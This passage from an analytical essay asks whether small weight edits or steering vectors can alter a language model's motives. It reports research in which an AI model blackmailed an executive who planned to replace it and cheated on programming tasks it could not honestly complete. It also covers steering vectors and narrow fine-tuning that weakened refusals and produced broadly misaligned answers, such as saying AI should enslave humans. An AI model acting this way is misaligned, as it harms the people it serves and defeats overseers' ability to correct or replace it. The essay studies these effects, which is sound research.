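where *w* stands for all the weights and θ is the angle between the change and the gradient. At a given length, the change has the greatest effect if it points along the gradient and no first-order effect if it is at right angles to it.

A random change is almost at right angles to any direction fixed in advance. In a model with *N* weights, we can choose *N* axes at right angles to one another, with the first along the gradient *g*. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of the cosines between any direction and these axes add up to 1. A random direction is no more likely to lie near one axis than another, so each square is 1/*N* on average, and its cosine with *g* is typically about 1/√*N* in size. For a model with 14 billion weights, that is about 1/118,000. If a change along the gradient raises the lead of "Sure" by 6, a random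 change of equal length typically moves it by about 0.00005.

The more bad motives a model could acquire, the more closely a random change is likely to align with at least one of them, but this effect grows slowly. For *K* behaviours with gradients at right angles to one another, the largest cosine between the change and any of the gradients is typically about √(2 ln *K*)/√*N*. With a million behaviours, this is only about five times the typical value for one.

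At each training step, the program calculates the gradient of the model's error and moves the weights in a direction that reduces it. If the data favour a certain behaviour, thousands of steps can add up to a change that is well aligned with that behaviour, even if the weights end up only a short distance from where they started.

A focal brain injury can have a large effect on a motive for its size, even though nothing directs the damage toward that motive. The injury affects many neighbouring neurons at once, and neighbours often do related work. Destroying the small part of the hypothalamus that makes mice attack would affect aggression far more than cutting the same number of connections scattered over the whole brain. Fine-tuning can also have a large effect on a motive with a small weight change, but there the reason is the training data rather than anatomy. The clinical cases therefore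 provide little evidence about fine-tuning.

### Where the approximation fails

The estimate *g*·δ holds only for short changes. The next term in the expansion is ½δᵀ*H*δ, where *H* describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. This term grows with the square of the change's length, and it matters more for random changes because their first term is so small. Training usually stops near a point where the gradient of the error is close to zero, so most of the harm from random noise comes from the second term. Enough noise can therefore ruin a model's arithmetic without pushing it towards any particular goal.

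The KL divergence has no first-order term, because it is at its minimum of zero when the weights have not changed. For a short weight change δ, it is approximately ½δᵀ*F*δ, where *F*, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to changes in each direction. Zhu and colleagues use this to show that if one training step keeps the KL divergence below *K*, the length of the step is at most about √(2*K*/μ), where μ is the lowest sensitivity among the directions the step uses. If *K* is 0.01 and μ is 0.02, the step can be no longer than about 1, but if μ is 0.0002, it can be ten times as long. A network with many redundant weights may have directions in which the sensitivity is almost zero, and a very long change along them would hardly affect the outputs on the inputs tested.

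A model's choice between words also has a threshold. If the model always picks the word with the higher score and "Sorry" leads "Sure" by 2, a weight change that cuts the lead by 1.9 has no visible effect, but one that cuts it by 2.1 makes the model pick "Sure" instead. In longer texts, one changed word can alter the rest of the answer, as it can after a hardware fault.

### Promises and larger groups

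In *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, Ji (2026) tested these ideas on small networks that choose between two workshops. In the difficult cases, a group has promised to run one workshop but the other would help more people. Ji showed the networks each case twice, with the order of the options reversed, and counted a choice only if the network picked the same workshop both times.

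In one experiment, twelve networks with 322 weights each had learned to keep the promise, and each had a twin that had learned to favour the larger group. Ji moved the weights of the first twelve networks by equal distances towards their twins, along a gradient, or in a random direction. The table shows the share of difficult cases in which these networks then chose the larger group.

| Length, relative to the original weights | Towards the twin | Along the gradient | Random |
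|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 19% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 98% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The first-order estimate is fairly accurate for the random changes. With 322 weights, a random change should have about 1/18 of the effect of an aligned one, so a random change of 0.4 should do about as much as a gradient change of 0.022. A gradient change of 0.025 switched no choices. But the estimate does not predict that the random changes of 0.4 would lower the networks' accuracy at identifying which workshop helps more people from 100% to 87%, while the gradient change of 0.025 did not lower it. It also does not predict the jump in the second column, where no choices have switched at 0.1 and all have switched by 0.4.

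The gradient switched choices with the shortest change, but it also reduced factual accuracy. At a length of 0.2, accuracy about which workshop helps more people fell to 85%, and at 0.4 the networks could name the promised workshop only 39% of the time. Moving towards the twin left both kinds of factual accuracy at 100%. So the direction that changes a behaviour fastest does not necessarily preserve other abilities. To first order, a change preserves an ability if it is at right angles to that ability's gradient *h*. Subtracting from *g* the part that lies along *h* gives such a change. Ji calculated the gradient only once, at the starting point. Ordinary training recalculates it at every step and might do less harm.

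In another experiment, 12 somewhat larger networks received a written description of the workshops and a signal for which of three questions to answer: which workshop the group should choose, which one keeps the promise, or which one helps more people. Each question had its own column of 48 weights. Ji replaced the "should choose" column with a copy of the "helps more people" column. The networks then recommended the larger group in 100% of difficult cases, up from 0%, and still answered the factual questions perfectly. After random changes of equal length to the same column, they recommended the larger group in 0.28% of difficult cases.

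The edited networks now answer "Which should the group choose?" with whatever they would have answered to "Which helps more people?" Although this looks like a clean change of priorities with every ability intact, the edit replaced one question with another and did not change how much a promise counts against a benefit. Ji scored the same answers against a more discriminating policy, which keeps a promise if the other workshop would help only one or two more people and breaks it if the difference is three or more. The edited networks chose the larger group in every case with a large difference, but they kept none of the promises in cases with a small one. For example, they broke a promise to four people in order to help five.

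Ji then built a model in which the weight of a promise is a single number. A small language model reads the descriptions and works out how many people each workshop would help and what kind of commitment the group has made. A final formula scores each workshop as *n* + *w*, where *n* is the number of people and *w* depends on the commitment. Training had set *w* to about 12.0 for an ordinary promise and 24.1 for a formal pledge. In the test cases, the numbers of people helped differed by at most six, so the model nearly always kept its commitments. Ji changed the two values of *w* to 2.5 and 4.5. An ordinary promise should then give way when the other workshop would help three more people, and a pledge when it would help five more.

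| Edit | Keeps promise, difference 1–2 | Breaks promise, difference 3–6 | Keeps pledge, difference 1–4 | Breaks pledge, difference 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 8% | 100% | 0% |
| Promise weight only | 92% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Both weights | 92% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Answer to "Which helps more?" | 0% | 100% | 17% | 83% |
| Random, equal length | 57% | 48% | 98% | 7% |

This time the trade-off shifted, and the model's factual accuracy stayed the same. Whenever the model should have broken a pledge but didn't, it had misread the number of people, sometimes by mistaking a room number for it. The two new numbers differ by exactly two, so as a side effect of the edit, the model scored some pairs of workshops equally and then chose whichever came first.

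Changing two weights is about as small as an edit can be by count, but this change is large when measured by length. The two weights moved by 9.5 and 19.6, which makes the change 81% as long as the original pair. The random edits in the last row were also more effective than random edits usually are, because Ji confined them to the same two weights. In two dimensions, a typical cosine is about 0.7, not 1/118,000. Choosing which two weights to change took most of the skill, and Ji knew which to choose because the model's design exposed them.

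The edit also fits the earlier distinction between drive and restraint. The number of extra people is the drive towards the larger workshop, and *w* is the restraint. Ji lowered the restraint and added no drive, so even this successful edit did not give the model a new motive. An edit to an image detector has the same ambiguity. An AI system changed three numbers in the detector, which doubled the odds it assigned to bottles, cups and bowls on its finest grid. It then found 9 of 43 small objects instead of 3, and its false alarms rose from 15 to 24. Ji got the same detections from the original model by rescaling its scores. The edited detector needed less evidence to report a small bottle but was no better at detecting one.

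Ji does not claim that these results apply to ordinary language models. In a planned test, an AI system would try to find such an edit in a model whose priorities are not visible. That stage has not begun because none of the models trained for it learned both policies well enough.

AI systems have found effective edits to ordinary language models, though these edits changed skills rather than priorities. *Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a leading language model examined a model with 0.8 billion weights, worked out why it got stuck in loops, and changed 131,072 of its weights, or 0.016%. The smaller model's accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The experiment did not compare these edits with random ones.

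In one experiment, an AI agent edited a mathematical model so that its solutions to differential equations scored higher for textual similarity to reference answers. Changing at most 0.0084% of the weights raised the score by 24% to 32% on one type of equation and roughly doubled it on another. The model had only started to write its formulas in the style of the references, and did not solve more equations correctly. In a second task, sorting short comments by emotion, the edits brought a real improvement, from 0.10 to between 0.40 and 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. A tiny edit can evidently make a large difference to a model that nobody designed for editing, but a higher score may not reflect the improvement the editor wanted. The same caution would apply to a score for honesty or kindness.

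### Rewriting one component

If a language model's weights could be split into components with recognisable functions, people could make such edits by hand. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) tried to split a language model with four layers and 67 million weights in this way. They divided each weight matrix into rank-one components, each with a read direction *a* and a write direction *b*, and trained the split so that only a few components matter for any given token. About 10,000 components were in use.

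Six components in one table were active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all on other colons. The researchers kept one component's read direction and replaced its write direction with one that raises the score of the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. To check for side effects, they measured the KL divergence on the 20 tokens on either side of each emoticon and on other text where the component does not matter.

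Bushnaq and colleagues also trained LoRA updates to do the same job as their hand edit. With ten examples, LoRA disturbed the nearby text less than the hand edit did but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few components used only for them, and they call the example "cherry picked" for that reason. The experiment shows that a person can sometimes predict what a rank-one change will do from its read and write directions. A motive, though, would have to affect many more kinds of text than a habit of typing surprised faces does.

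The method may not work as well in larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied it to one table of weights in Qwen-3-8B, which has eight billion weights, and deleted the components that seemed most responsible for a chosen feature of the activations. This was only 0.9 times as selective as deleting components at random, compared with 6.7 times for their own method, which also uses the activations to decide how to split the table. They were comparing a rival method with their own, and they deleted components instead of rewriting them, but the gap is large.

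### Where an edit works and where a fact is stored

Experiments on models' knowledge of facts give a strong reason not to conclude from a successful edit that the edited weights had stored the behaviour. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J, an older model with six billion weights, using a method called causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model predicts "Seattle" with a probability of 0.92. Adding noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" lowers the probability to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time. The layers where this makes the model predict "Seattle" again seem to carry the fact.

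An editing method called ROME makes a rank-one change to a single layer so that the model gives a false answer instead of the true one. Its inventors used causal tracing to help choose the layer. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing the fact should work best in the layers where its tracing signal is strongest. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts and found that it did not. At layer 6, the usual choice, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger signal (a correlation of −0.13), and in most layers there was almost no relation. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME worked well at layer 6 even for facts that tracing suggested were stored in other layers.

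*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) found the same problem with truthfulness, which is closer to a motive. The attention part of each layer is divided into units called heads, and the model tested had 1,024. Earlier researchers had picked out the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones, and adding a fixed vector at these heads made the model more truthful. Doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect, which seemed to confirm that the chosen heads were special.

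But a fixed vector may be far from the best edit at a given location. When Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could for each set of heads, the random sets often did as well as the chosen ones, and both did nearly as well as fine-tuning the heads in every layer. They then tried editing 24 randomly picked heads one at a time. For five of these, editing the single head worked about as well as the full fine-tuning, although none of the five distinguished true answers from false ones well.

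In some networks, tracing could not guide an edit even in principle. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) examines models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. A researcher may trace a computation to the third pass, but any change to the weights affects every pass.

Locating a behaviour first can still be of some practical use. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) reports an experiment on agent models from five families that sometimes need human correction. For each model, the researchers used the same corrections to train two LoRA updates, one only in the layers that seemed to cause the mistakes and one in all layers. In Qwen, the first update had 3.3 million trainable parameters and the second had 15 million. The results for localised editing were mixed.

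These findings weaken step 2 of the inference from brain damage but strengthen step 4. Step 2 assumes that if a change at some site alters someone's motives, the motives are located there. In language models, that reasoning fails for facts and for truthfulness. But step 4 can be true even if step 2 is false. If editing any of several unrelated heads can make a model more truthful, then a small change can affect truthfulness even if truthfulness is not located in one small place, and training could make such a change in many places.

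## Steering vectors compared with brain stimulation

Adding a steering vector is more like electrical stimulation of the brain than any other way of changing a model's behaviour. It is also directly relevant to step 4 of the inference, because an edit or further training can change the weights to produce much the same effect.

### Making a vector

The usual recipe needs one set of texts that shows a trait and another that does not. The experimenter runs the model on both, records the activations at a chosen layer, averages them over each set and subtracts:

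*v* = (average with the trait) − (average without it).

Whatever the two sets have in common, such as grammar, mostly cancels out. Suppose a layer had only three activations, which averaged (2, 5, 1) over cheerful letters and (2, 1, 2) over gloomy ones. Then *v* = (0, 4, −1). When the model processes a new text, the experimenter replaces its activations *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + *kv*,

where *k* is the dose. At a dose of ½, the activations (3, 2, 2) become (3, 4, 1.5). A negative dose pushes the model away from the trait.

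The subtraction also keeps any accidental difference between the two sets. If the cheerful letters happen to be longer, *v* will partly be a vector for length. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) tried to limit this problem in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. To get the vector for "desperate", they averaged the activations over the desperate stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. Then they removed the directions in which activations varied most on emotionally neutral text.

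### From a temporary push to a stored one

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running list of activations, *h*. That output can include a bias, which is a fixed list of numbers *c* that the layer adds whatever the input. Steering the output *Wz* + *c* gives

(*Wz* + *c*) + *kv* = *Wz* + (*c* + *kv*).

Replacing *c* with *c* + *kv* therefore has exactly the same effect as adding *kv* at every token. If *h* has 5,120 entries, the replacement changes 5,120 stored numbers. Qwen3.5-27B, a model of that width, has about five million weights for each of them. (If a layer has no bias, a developer can give it one.)

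*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) already describes steering as adding a learned bias, and *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) includes experiments that freeze every weight and train only the added vectors. Steering is equivalent to adding a fixed bias only when its strength is the same at every token, so a fixed bias cannot reproduce steering applied only to the user's prompt.

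A change of only 5,120 numbers can still be large in magnitude. In one experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues added vectors with half the magnitude of the typical activation vector at the same layer.

Training can also unintentionally add such a push to the weights. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with some trait produces data unrelated to that trait, and a "student" copy of the same model picks up the trait by training on the data. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) told a teacher that it loved cats and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to cats and fine-tuned a student on 10,000 examples with a low-rank update. The student then named cats more often when asked for its favourite animal.

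They measured the average shift that the cat instruction caused in the teacher's activations and the average shift that fine-tuning caused in the student's. These two vectors grew closer in direction as training went on. When they reset the student's activations along its own vector to their original values, more than half of the new preference disappeared. The teacher also passed on the preference through numbers when they steered it with the cat vector instead of giving it the instruction.

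Student models even learned random vectors, though these gave them no recognisable trait. For four of the 16 animals, the vector could not make the original model prefer the animal, and the students did not learn that preference either.

The effect has limits. None of three models acquired the preference when Blank and colleagues trained all the weights instead of a low-rank update. The effect also failed to appear with the simplest training algorithm, which lets a few very large adjustments outweigh the weak signal from the vector. Demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples, which *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) attributes to noise in the evidence the student must use to recover the vector. Still, ordinary-looking data stored a push toward a preference that nobody would have guessed from reading the numbers.

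### The mouse and the cheese

A preference for cats shows up only in what the model writes, but in an earlier experiment the target was visible in the network's actions. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million weights that steers a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always near the top right corner. When other researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

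About halfway through, the network has 128 grids of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 in all. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the grids tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these 11 with ones from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork between cheese and corner in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

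Then they set a single activation in one grid to a large positive value. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and headed for the spot in the maze that matched the activation's position. This did not always work, especially when the spot was far from the usual route to the corner. Editing all 11 grids worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

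They also made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it made no difference. Adding a vector for the top right corner attracted the mouse to that corner, but subtracting it did nothing.

In the terms used here, most of this looks more like a change of belief than a change of goal, though Mini and colleagues describe it as steering the network's goals. A mouse that runs to the wrong spot because one activation marks that spot as cheese still has the same taste for cheese. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The experiment shows that changing one activation can redirect competent, goal-directed behaviour, but not that a single activation can encode a motive.

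### A vector from insecure code

To make the steering vector in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. They then gave the original and fine-tuned models the same requests without the answers and averaged the difference between their activations. They added three times this average to the original model's activations at layers 22 to 25 of 64 while it read a prompt and wrote the next three tokens, then let it continue without steering.

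They tested the model on two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT (313 prompts) and HEx-PHI (300), neither of which is mainly about code. An answer counted only if one AI judge found it harmful and rated its coherence above 50 out of 100. They repeated the experiment on five other models, using different layers. None of the original models gave such answers to more than 5% of requests.

| Model | StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | StrongREJECT, steered | HEx-PHI, fine-tuned | HEx-PHI, steered |
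|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 12% | 18% | 22% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13% | 20% | 26% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 20% | 23% | 29% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22% | 58% | 33% | 62% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2% | 11% | 7% | 15% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 1% | 20% | 8% | 34% |

Steering did more harm in all six models than the fine-tuning from which the vectors were derived. The dose of 3 makes this less surprising, since it is three times the average shift that fine-tuning caused. The differences between models are hard to interpret because the layers and the amount of fine-tuning also varied. Small gaps in the table mean little, because what appears to be the same setting on Qwen3.5-27B scored 23% on StrongREJECT in the table and 34% in a separate comparison of layers.

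A control experiment shows that the direction mattered. A vector from fine-tuning on *secure* code, at the same dose and layers, produced no harmful answers, and nearly all the answers were coherent. But the model fine-tuned on secure code itself gave harmful answers to 10% of one set and 15% of the other. The average shift at those four layers apparently did not include whatever had weakened the model's safety training.

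The rates measure compliance with harmful requests, so the vector may only have weakened a restraint. Fine-tuning may have done the same when Qwen2.5-7B stopped refusing. Harmful behaviour that nobody had asked for would be stronger evidence of a new motive.

### Electrodes and vectors

An electrode acts on whatever tissue lies near its tip. A steering vector usually changes all the activations in one layer, or a few, but shifts them only along a particular direction. The laser experiment on aggression in mice is therefore a closer match to steering than Mr B.'s electrodes, because the researchers chose five neurons according to the pattern they contributed to.

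**Dose.** Both methods have a useful range of doses. Too little stimulation has no visible effect, and stronger stimulation can produce a different behaviour, as when stronger light turned mounting into attack in mice. With steering, the response can be quite smooth. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), AI agents chose between a safe option and a risky one. Unsteered agents took the risk only when it paid about 125 tokens (the game's currency), while steered agents took it at a little over 50. Changing the steering strength moved this threshold gradually. Agents whose prompt described them as risk-takers took the risk at 20.

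High doses make the model incoherent. Cao, Lou and colleagues tried five doses on Qwen3.5-27B, this time at layers 0 to 15. The rate of coherent harmful answers rose from 0.3% at a dose of 1 to 37% at 2.5, then fell to 13% at 3 and zero at 5. Only four of the model's 313 answers at a dose of 5 were coherent enough to count, so the drop to zero reflected incoherence rather than a return to safety.

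**Reversibility.** Mr B. went back to his old records when his stimulator's batteries ran down, and a steered model returns to normal in the next conversation. Within a conversation, though, the effect can outlast the steering, just as mice kept choosing water after the light stimulation stopped. Cao, Lou and colleagues steered only the first three tokens of an answer that could run to 600, and the model then continued from that compromised beginning.

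Repeated stimulation lowered the thresholds in Wise's rats, so the tissue had changed. Steering leaves the weights unchanged. If someone stores the vector as a bias, anyone who knows the vector can subtract it and restore the original model exactly. Without knowing it, they can only steer in the opposite direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a 70-billion-weight model that fine-tuning on risky financial advice had made broadly misaligned, lowering its alignment score from 98.7 to 45.2. Steering with an honesty vector from the original model recovered part of that drop. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found the same in artificial tasks, where one direction could produce misalignment and partly reverse it.

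An electrode that made a rat eat often made it drink or gnaw as well. Steering a model towards one behaviour can also change others. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards one behaviour at a time and had another model score the answers for 67 behaviours. They found side effects in 33% to 50% of the pairs of behaviours they tested. The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, and many were part of a general shift between long, elaborate answers and short ones. Some were asymmetric. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

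In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), vectors for five traits, including deference, all mainly made an agent more autonomous and less deferential. Without steering, the agent never ran code, and 78% of its actions were questions to the user. With the autonomy vector, 48% of its actions ran code and 5% were questions.

Steering can also weaken some of a model's abilities. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) chose doses that preserved the model's scores on certain tests, and found that abilities those tests didn't cover could still decline. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combined 11 measures of side effects in two models. No steering method offered a better trade-off than asking for the behaviour in the prompt, although some weak doses slightly improved other measures. A modest dose can probably leave abilities mostly intact, but a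 few good test scores are not enough to establish this.

Neither Mr B.'s electrodes nor the light that made sated mice thirsty seems to have supplied the knowledge that the new behaviour needed. Steering vectors also seem to work best when the model already has the knowledge a behaviour needs. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering with prompting on several kinds of behaviour. Steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting. It scored only 51.4 on imitations of public figures, which require a lot of knowledge, while prompting scored 89.1.

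The insecure-code vector fits this pattern. It came from programming requests, yet the steered model gave usable answers about other crimes, with fewer irrelevant mentions of programming than the fine-tuned model. The details must have come from what the model already knew. Steering can do more than select existing behavior, though. In the maze network, the edited activation specified where the mouse should go.

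### How often steering fails

Striking demonstrations can give the same false impression as striking case reports. Ong and colleagues tried to steer 67 behaviours in three models and succeeded reliably with 52, 52 and 47 of them, so 22% to 30% failed. Even a vector that works on average can backfire on particular prompts. Braun found, in 36 sets of two-choice questions, that steering was more reliable when the activation differences averaged to make the vector pointed in similar directions. If they point in widely different directions, their average represents none of them well.

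A steering vector's effect can also change with the task. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) moved vectors for writing style to summaries and emails, where several became much weaker and one, for writing like a tweet, became stronger. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) used emotion vectors in games about trust and sharing. The effects depended heavily on the model and the game, and were sometimes the opposite of what people would do. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted failed prompts by cause. In the most common type, which made up 30% to 90% of failures, the model did not seem to represent the concept for that prompt at all.

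These failures barely weaken the existence claim, because one success is enough to establish it. They matter more for the accident claim. Ong and colleagues found that random directions changed behaviour scores by about 0.007 points, far less than their test could reliably detect. Refusals may be more fragile, since Cao, Lou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which random vectors made models comply with harmful requests more often. A random vector might therefore be much more likely to remove a restraint than to create a particular new aim.

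### Style, role or goal

A sceptic could accept all this and still argue that steering changes only the style of a model's output or the character it plays. For example, a vector that makes the output more cheerful by adding exclamation marks does not give the model a goal.

The objection about style is easier to answer. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, then used its choices to give each activity a chess-style rating. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised its rating by an average of 212 points. On the usual chess scale, that would raise the activity's chance of being chosen over an equally rated one from 50% to about 77%. The "hostile" vector lowered ratings by 303 points, which would reduce that chance from 50% to about 15%.

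Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes a test in which the model works as an email assistant at a fictional company and discovers that an executive who plans to replace it is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release, used blackmail in 22% of such tests. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it. The "desperate" vector also made the model cheat more on programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed composed, so the vector was not just changing the model's style.

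At moderate strength, the "anger" vector also increased blackmail, but at high strength the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. It still acted, but it no longer pursued the same goal sensibly.

The objection about roles is harder to dismiss. Anthropic compares the model to an actor playing a character, and an actor who plays a desperate man does not become one. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the emotion vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current passage rather than a lasting state of the assistant, which makes them more like passing moods than motives. But the distinction between role and motive is less clear if someone stores the vector as a bias. A model that played the same part in every conversation, and acted on it even when nothing in the prompt suggested it, would meet most of the inference's standard for having a goal. The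 blackmail and cheating experiments did not test for this.

Steering might also work by changing a belief, as in the maze. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) points out that stories about desperate people are also stories about desperate situations, so the vector may represent the situation rather than the emotion. A steered model might then blackmail the executive because it wrongly treats its position as hopeless. One could check by keeping the vector on and telling the model that the replacement has been cancelled. A mistaken belief would be the better explanation if the blackmail stopped, but much harder to defend if it continued with nothing left to gain.

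## Broad misalignment after narrow training

Emergent misalignment (broadly harmful behaviour after narrow training) persists in the weights and carries over into every conversation, unlike the effect of a steering vector. It is the strongest candidate so far for the change of goals in step 4 of the inference.

### Insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. Each answer in the training data was code with an undisclosed security hole. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new programming tasks. But it also began to give alarming answers to questions unrelated to code. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, and suggested hiring a contract killer to a user who complained about their husband.

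Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values and for coherence. The researchers discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for values. On eight selected questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. Nadaf points out that the figure was only 6% on a wider set of 48 questions, which the researchers had fixed in advance. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50%, while weaker models hardly changed.

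Betley and colleagues also trained several models for comparison. One was trained on secure code. Another was trained on the same insecure code, but the user in the data asked for the security holes, for example to teach a class. Neither became misaligned in a similar way. The second result is more informative because the code was the same and only the apparent intention behind it differed.

The researchers also trained a model to comply with harmful requests, which provides a test of disinhibition. If insecure code merely weakened GPT-4o's restraint, the insecure-code model should behave like this one. Instead, the compliant model answered harmful requests but otherwise behaved well, whereas the insecure-code model typically still refused explicit harmful requests and gave harmful advice to people who had not asked for it. This double dissociation is hard to explain by a loss of restraint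 alone, though it does not prove that the two behaviors have separate mechanisms. The distinction is less clear in other models. After similar training on insecure code, some of the Qwen models in the steering experiments complied with up to a third of harmful requests.

Fine-tuning on data without code can also cause misalignment. In another experiment, the researchers told a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. The resulting data contained many numbers with ugly associations, such as 666 and 911. Models fine-tuned on this data, with the instruction removed, gave misaligned answers most often when the question was formatted like the training examples. Similarly, asking the insecure-code models to answer inside a Python template made misaligned answers more frequent, even in models that had seemed unaffected.

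### Why a narrow lesson might spread

Nadaf distinguishes two families of explanation. One is the inference account, in which the training data is evidence about its author. Someone who hands over sabotaged code without warning is probably malicious or reckless in other ways too. A model that has learned to track who is writing would revise its estimate of the author. It uses that estimate for every kind of text, so the revision affects every kind of answer.

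On the accumulation account, misalignment becomes broad because side effects of the narrow training add up. Training moves the weights in whatever directions improve the narrow task, and some of those directions also affect unrelated behaviour.

On either account, the weight change must point partly along the gradient of the broad behaviour, but the accounts differ on why. On the inference account, the model already has a shared variable for the author, and changing it is an easy way to fit the data. On the accumulation account, the weights happen to serve several purposes.

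The educational comparison favours inferred malice as the explanation, because spillover from learning to write the same code should be much the same whoever asked for it. Betley and colleagues call this the "current best explanation" in the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

Training itself seems to favour the broad change. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment usually rose as the error on the narrow training data fell. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning schedules, but found no version that fitted the data equally well and behaved better elsewhere. Earlier work, summarised in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), similarly argues that the broad solution fits the data better and is more stable than a narrow one. Either account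 could explain these findings.

One of Zhang and colleagues' results is hard to reconcile with the inference account. They collected chemistry questions from an online forum and made two datasets, one with the most upvoted answer to each question and one with the most downvoted. Training on the downvoted answers caused more misalignment, which fits that account. But training on the upvoted answers also caused some, even though a well-liked chemistry answer doesn't seem to imply that its author is malicious.

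In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) offer a third explanation, that misalignment comes from training a model to state what it "believes" to be false. They wrote answers to school mathematics problems at five levels of wrongness and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions was 4% after training on the mildest errors and over 60% after training on the worst, with little loss of general ability. The fine-tuned model wrote wrong answers to new problems, but in multiple-choice tests it still gave the true answers a higher probability.

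They also taught the model false versions of 12 recent news events in two ways. One dataset contained instructions to assert the falsehood, and the other described a consistent world in which it was true. For 11 of the 12 events, the second dataset caused less misalignment, and the model also came closer to treating the falsehood as true.

The inference account can explain much of this, because an author who keeps asserting what he knows to be false is a liar. But if it explained everything, the data that did more harm should look more like the work of a bad character. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured both kinds of data against eight activation directions for traits such as dishonesty and evil, and found similar scores.

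*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) says the cause of broad misalignment after narrow training "remains contested", partly because the evidence for each account comes from different models, data and tests.

### Villains and sarcasm

If a model has a variable for the kind of author it is imitating, researchers should be able to find it and change it directly. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for it in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set, here 2.1 million. Each direction is called a feature, and many respond to something a person can recognise.

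The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice or insecure code and picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most on a set of 44 questions. Then they steered the original model with each feature, keeping the share of incoherent answers to 10% or less. Adding the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them made the misaligned versions behave better.

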